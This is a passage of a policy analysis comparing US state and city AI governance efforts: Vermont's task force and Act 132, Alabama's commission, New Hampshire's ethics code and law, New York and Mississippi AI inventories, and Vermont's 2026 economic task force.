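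At their first meeting, in 2019, the members of Alabama's commission elected the state's Secretary of Commerce, Greg Canfield, as chair and Waggoner as vice chair. Business Alabama's *Alabama Experts Assembled to Exploit AI Prospects* described their job as exploring five areas to learn what government needed to do to support AI research and technology. The areas included health care, education, transportation and government, so the commission could have studied many of the same subjects as Vermont's. The two differed mostly in purpose. Vermont's task force also wanted to help AI businesses, but it had to consider whether the state should regulate them.

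The commission planned further meetings, all open to the public. Two Auburn University engineering professors, Hari Narayanan and Gerry Dozier, were still members in late March 2020, according to *Auburn Engineering professors shaping future of AI in Alabama* (Anthony, 2020).

The Alabama commission's report was due on May 1, 2020. The Alabama Legislature's resolution, *Alabama 2019 SJR71 Enrolled* (2019), required the commission to send the report to the governor and legislature, and required the governor's office to post it online. Inside Global Tech found no report later that month and suggested that the pandemic had delayed it. A copy is still not readily available, so it is unclear what the commission recommended or whether it wanted a permanent successor.

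Alabama created a standing body in 2021 through *Alabama SB 78 ("Council on Advanced Technology")*. The council must report each year to the governor and legislature with any recommendations on advanced technology and AI. In that respect it resembles the permanent commission that Vermont's task force wanted. Legislators may have taken the idea from Alabama's own commission, but that is only a guess without the commission's report.

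### Was Vermont first?

New York City's task force law took effect in January 2018, and the task force convened that May, four months before Vermont's first met. City officials called it the first in the nation. Richardson more precisely describes the law as the first in a US jurisdiction to create a task force on government use of automated decision systems. This does not contradict Vermont's claim, which is about states.

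Washington State's study is not a strong rival to Vermont's either. Fortune (2019) described the Washington study as very narrow because it dealt only with AI's effect on employment in the state.

California's Little Hoover Commission, a permanent state body that reviews how the state's government works, published advice on AI in November 2018, when Vermont's task force had been meeting for only two months. The commission must have started work well before it published, so California may have been first on a loose reading of "formal investigation". Vermont has a better claim to the first temporary body created by state law to study AI as a whole, including whether to regulate it. That distinction is real, but smaller than the task force's own description implies.

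### Mandates, hearings and follow-through

New York City's task force had a narrow mandate and the most precise questions of the four bodies, but many of its recommendations were general. It also depended on the city for information, because it couldn't write good rules for the city's systems without knowing what they were. Vermont's task force didn't have a list of its state's systems either, but it didn't need one to adapt a code of ethics from a European document.

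A broad mandate does let members respond to whatever the public raises. At New York City's second public forum, two tenants of the Atlantic Plaza Towers testified that their landlord planned to install facial recognition at the entrance. A chair and another member of the task force later met with the tenants' association. But the law covered only city agencies, so the task force could only list private housing as a topic for future consideration. A similar complaint in Vermont would have fallen within that task force's mandate.

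Public hearings did not guarantee influence. New York City held two forums and at least five smaller community sessions, and its task force collected more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members. Yet Richardson reports that the chairs ended public comments at the first forum 30 minutes early, and that the city never advertised several of the community sessions on the task force's website. Vermont held five hearings, but legislators still did not adopt the independent commission because they preferred something smaller. New York State's law made hearings optional.

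The breadth of a study also had little effect on the breadth of the government's response. Vermont's task force examined private companies' AI, which New York City's could not do, but both governments responded by making an executive branch official responsible for the government's own systems. New York City did so on the day its report came out, while Vermont took 28 months. Vermont's arrangement is harder to undo because it was made by law, which a governor cannot repeal, while New York City's was made by an executive order that a new mayor can revoke.

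Vermont also had a legislator, Cina, who stayed involved from the task force's creation to Act 132, and this continuity may have helped. In New York City, Vacca had left the City Council by the time the task force reported, and Koo had to start again with a new bill.

Four cases are too few to separate these influences, particularly when the places differ so much in size and politics. Their timing also differed. New York City and Vermont finished before the pandemic spread widely in the United States, while Alabama's deadline fell in the pandemic's first months and New York State's at the end of its first year. The two bodies with published reports were also the two that started in 2018, so their success may be due more to their early start than to their design.

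## What later state AI governance took from Vermont

Denise Reilly-Hughes, who leads Vermont's Agency of Digital Services, told VTDigger (2025) that Vermont was the first state to have an AI director and the first to have an AI council, both through Act 132. She said dozens of states had since followed its example.

The claim about the director is more plausible than the claim about the council. New York City created its algorithms officer in 2019, but that was a city post, and there is no obvious earlier example in a state government. The claim about the council depends on what counts as an AI council. Alabama's Council on Advanced Technology, created in 2021, a year before Act 132, makes recommendations on AI along with other technology. At most, Vermont had the first state council devoted to AI alone.

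Many states set up bodies to study AI. In December 2024, Maine Governor Janet Mills's *An Order Establishing the Maine Artificial Intelligence Task Force* counted at least 26 other states that had or were developing one. Ocean State Media's *Rhode Island releases its roadmap for AI* later gave a count of 38. These figures include temporary task forces, so they don't show how many states have a director or a standing council. They also don't show that any state copied Vermont, since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gave governors a separate reason to study AI.

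### New Hampshire's code of ethics

The clearest case of borrowing is in neighboring New Hampshire, where the Department of Information Technology issued a three-page code of ethics for generative AI and automated decision systems in 2023. Its commissioner, Denis Goulet, had become interested in the subject that April at a meeting of government technology officials, where almost every idea for automating services involved AI. Some state agencies were already looking for ways to use AI, and he wanted rules in place before they went ahead. In the Concord Monitor's *Parts of the state’s new Code of Ethics about A.I* (2023), he credited Vermont's task force with "pretty extensive work on AI" and said, "We leveraged work extensively that Vermont had done."

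Some of the wording in New Hampshire's code closely matches Vermont's draft code, but both may come from the EU guidelines that the task force condensed. The New Hampshire code's requirement that AI should "neither cause nor exacerbate harm or otherwise adversely affect human beings" appears word for word in the EU guidelines. Both documents also require that people who interact with AI can "keep full and effective self-determination over themselves" and take part in the democratic process.

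Ken Weeks, New Hampshire's chief information security officer, told the newspaper that Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics had inspired the sentence about harm. The wording comes from the EU, though Weeks may well have had Asimov in mind. Goulet later told legislators that the code drew on several other codes, including the EU's, so his department could have taken these sentences from the EU directly or by way of Vermont. Goulet's own account is therefore better evidence of Vermont's influence than the matching phrases.

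New Hampshire's code is stricter than Vermont's on automated decisions. It bars every government organization in the state from using "automated final decision systems", which decide without a person, while Vermont's 2023 code only limits the decisions that a system may make on its own. The term may have come from Vermont, since Act 132 also calls such systems "final". But New York State's *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024) has a nearly identically worded ban, and there is no evidence that New York officials took it from either state.

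Goulet explained the rule using the example of an unemployment insurance claim. A case manager could have a system gather information overnight, but a person would still have to approve or reject the claim. The rule is sensible for benefits but goes too far as a rule for all software. Read literally, it would forbid the security tools on Vermont's inventory from blocking an attack without human approval.

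### New Hampshire puts the code into law

In 2024 Thomas Cormen, a Democratic representative and former computer science professor at Dartmouth, proposed a law on state agencies' use of AI. Garry Rayno of InDepthNH.org reported that Goulet opposed the bill although he agreed with most of its aims. Goulet thought that the technology was changing too fast for statutes and that his department needed to correct problems quickly.

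Some members of the New Hampshire House committee wondered whether a commission should first recommend what the state ought to do, much as Vermont's task force had. Cormen had already asked the Speaker about a special committee, and the Speaker wasn't interested. New Hampshire therefore used the results of Vermont's study without repeating it.

The legislature passed Cormen's bill, and it took effect on July 1, 2024. The law, in the New Hampshire General Court's *Use of Artificial Intelligence by State Agencies* (2024), bans three uses of AI by state agencies:

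- classifying people in ways that lead to unlawful discrimination
- real-time biometric surveillance of public spaces, except by police with a warrant
- deceptive or malicious deepfakes, which are digitally altered recordings of people

The law requires a human to review a system's decision only if nobody could reverse it afterward. This requirement is much narrower than the ban in the department's code of ethics. The rejection of an unemployment claim can usually be reversed on appeal, so under this provision alone an agency could arguably let software decide the claim. But the law also requires agencies to comply with the code, which still prohibits that.

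This arrangement gives the code legal force while apparently leaving the department free to revise it, so Goulet kept some of the flexibility he had wanted. It also extends the code to the legislature and the courts, whereas the department's own policies, like Vermont's 2023 code, cover only the executive branch.

New Hampshire has also moved toward an inventory. State law requires an annual public report on agencies' AI systems, and the state's *New Hampshire State Use of AI Policy* (2024) directs agencies to report every system in development or use. High-risk systems must undergo an ethical review by the program's owner, the head of the agency and someone from the Attorney General's office. Including a reviewer from outside the agency is an advantage over a purely internal check.

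The New Hampshire General Court's *SB657* (2026) would have required by law a fuller inventory of the executive branch's AI. The House passed an amended version, but the Senate refused to accept it, according to the General Court's record of the bill.

### Inventories in New York State and Mississippi

New York State and Mississippi both compiled AI inventories in 2025. There is no good evidence that either state used Vermont's inventory as a model, but their choices are useful for judging it.

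| | Vermont, 2026 | New York State, 2025 | Mississippi, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Automated decision systems in state government, including internal ones | AI that directly affects the public | AI that agencies use or are considering |
| Checking | The Division reviews a list compiled by its own agency | The state's technology office did not validate agencies' answers | The heads of agencies without AI must confirm this in a letter |
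| Publication | In the agency's annual report | Online, but agencies can ask to withhold systems | In a report by the state's technology department |

New York's list of AI programs is short for such a large government. Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported any, for a total of 19, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use*. The entries range from Google Translate to companion robots for lonely older people. Vermont, with about a thirtieth of New York's population, lists 26 systems.

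Several well-known programs are missing from the list. The Department of Motor Vehicles has used facial recognition to detect fraud since 2010, but reported only a tool for verifying documents and another for translating forms. The state's homeland security department reported Dataminr, which monitors possible threats, but the State Police, who also use it, do not appear on the list. Dru Rai, the head of the state's technology office, told legislators that he guessed the list was "smaller than it should be". He wasn't sure whether agencies had withheld systems for privacy or safety reasons.

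New York's main mistake was to limit the inventory to AI that directly affects the public. Each agency had to decide for itself what "directly" meant, and the list left out "back-office" tools. If Vermont had published only the two systems it labels "direct", its list would have omitted the software that flags tax returns and the software that writes up ambulance records. California, which reports on high-risk systems, reported none for 2025, despite public controversies over several programs. Vermont's broad definition produces some clutter, but an almost empty list is a bigger problem.

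Mississippi dealt better with agencies that report nothing. In April 2025 its Department of Information Technology Services asked every state agency either to fill in a standard spreadsheet or to send a letter from its head stating that the agency neither used nor was considering AI. After the June 1 deadline, staff listed the agencies that had not replied (*2025 AI Inventory Report*, 2025).

A letter shows that an agency claims to have nothing to report, rather than having failed to respond. It isn't proof, because the agency's head may not know what its staff use. New Yorkers can't tell whether the State Police had nothing to report, forgot, or got permission to leave something out. Vermont could also require a letter at very little cost.

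New York's next list, due on December 30, 2026, may not be much better. The technology office says it has given agencies more training. However, in June it changed its policy so that the reporting duty covers "state agencies" instead of "state entities". It didn't explain whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority still have to report. It also dropped a provision that would have made some agencies assess risks jointly with the office.

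### From government systems to private companies

States have also begun to regulate AI outside government, a subject Vermont's task force had wanted a permanent commission to examine. A New Hampshire law on civil suits over the fraudulent use of deepfakes took effect on January 1, 2025. In December 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced new reporting guidelines for AI developers.

Vermont's Act 156, which restricts AI therapy, took effect as soon as the governor signed it in June 2026. It prohibits companies from providing or advertising the banned services, according to PPC Land's *Vermont bans AI-only therapy and tightens data broker rules* (2026). Act 138, which the governor signed within a day of Act 156, tightens the rules for companies that trade in personal data. Its core provisions take effect on January 1, 2027.

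Act 132 required the Advisory Council to advise legislators by January 2025 on whether the Division should cover AI outside state government. The Council recommended that it and the Division become a "hub" that collects and shares good practices and offers others a governance framework. It did not ask for power over companies. It warned that a wider role would probably need funding, permanent staff and the authority to make rules, and it did not recommend which part of state government should regulate AI.

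Four months later, Combs and Raiche put the advice more strongly in their slides for a House committee, recommending that "AI oversight" be extended to private-sector applications. "Oversight" suggests the power to inspect companies or order them to change, which the Council's report had not proposed. The report is the better guide to the Council's recommendations because it was the formal answer to the legislature's question.

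The Council did agree with the task force on independence. It thought that if Vermont ever created a regulator for new technology, the Council should continue to provide oversight, but as a separate body with weaker ties to state agencies. It also asked for six more members, including experts in copyright and digital privacy and a representative of small businesses. In 2026 the Vermont General Assembly added none of those three seats and left the Division's remit unchanged.

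### The bills that failed and Act 101

Representative Monique Priestley led two attempts in 2025 to regulate companies more broadly. She and eight others sponsored H.340, the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating developers and deployers* (2025), which covered automated systems used in "consequential decisions" about consumers and aimed to prevent discrimination. H.341 would have set safety standards for "inherently dangerous" AI systems. Both bills applied to developers, who make a system, and deployers, who use it on customers or the public.

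Neither bill got out of committee. LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed H.341 in committee in June 2026, and ungovr's *Vermont*, an unofficial guide to AI laws, records that both bills died. H.262, on automated decisions and the monitoring of employees, also died in committee. Its subject was close to the duty to report on jobs that Act 132 had omitted. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills in the legislature that meets in 2027.

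Cina had more success with H.814, which became Act 101. Its new chapter on "neurological rights" recognizes rights including privacy of mental and neural data, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorized access to one's brain activity. These rights could matter a great deal if devices that read or stimulate the brain become common. For now they are mostly a statement of principle, because the chapter sets no penalties and doesn't define its main terms. The Vermont General Assembly asked the Advisory Council to propose definitions by January 2027.

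The guide by ungovr also describes Act 101, incorrectly, as requiring disclosure whenever AI is used in health care or human services. The act's statement of intent mentions transparency, but nothing in the enacted text requires a doctor, insurer or agency to disclose the use of AI. The act leaves any such rules to the Council's recommendations. It also calls for the Council to propose pilot projects that use AI to involve the public in decisions about public finance.

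### The 2026 economic task force

On May 18, 2026, the day he signed Act 101, Governor Scott created the Vermont Artificial Intelligence Economic Task Force. It is to assess how AI is changing each part of the state's economy and propose action on workforce, investment and policy. Neale Lunderville, head of the utility Vermont Gas, is the chair, and Reilly-Hughes and Lindsay Kurrle, the Secretary of Commerce and Community Development, are co-chairs. According to the University of Vermont, the governor said his appointees came from almost every county.

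Vermont Business Magazine's *Governor Scott establishes Vermont AI Economic Taskforce* describes three working groups. One, led by Kirk Dombrowski of the University of Vermont, is to write an "AI readiness framework" by the end of 2026. Another is to produce a toolkit to help small employers adopt AI, and the third is to produce a guide for communities and a map of AI's effects on Vermont's towns.

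The first recommendations concerned state government. Within 90 days, or by mid-August, the members were to work with Reilly-Hughes to identify up to five opportunities for state employees to serve the public better with AI. They also had to design training for agency leaders. It is unclear whether they met the deadline.

The economic task force takes up some of what the legislature left undone after 2020, when bills on business incentives and AI education did not pass. Lunderville argues that AI could help small companies and rural towns compete. He told VTDigger that a small manufacturer might use AI to draft a request for proposals in five hours instead of 20, and that town governments run by volunteers and part-time clerks could hand some routine tasks to AI.

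Unlike the 2018 task force's charge, the governor's announcement does not mention regulation. It does mention "areas of concern", and the new body could recommend rules as part of its policy work. But everything it must produce is meant to help people adopt AI or prepare for its effects, and none of it is specifically about what companies should be forbidden to do.

Its structure also gives Reilly-Hughes two roles that could conflict. She co-chairs a body that looks for new uses of AI in state government, and she appoints the director who reviews those uses. The governor's office describes the new task force as a complement to the Advisory Council, which could comment on the task force's proposals but not block them.
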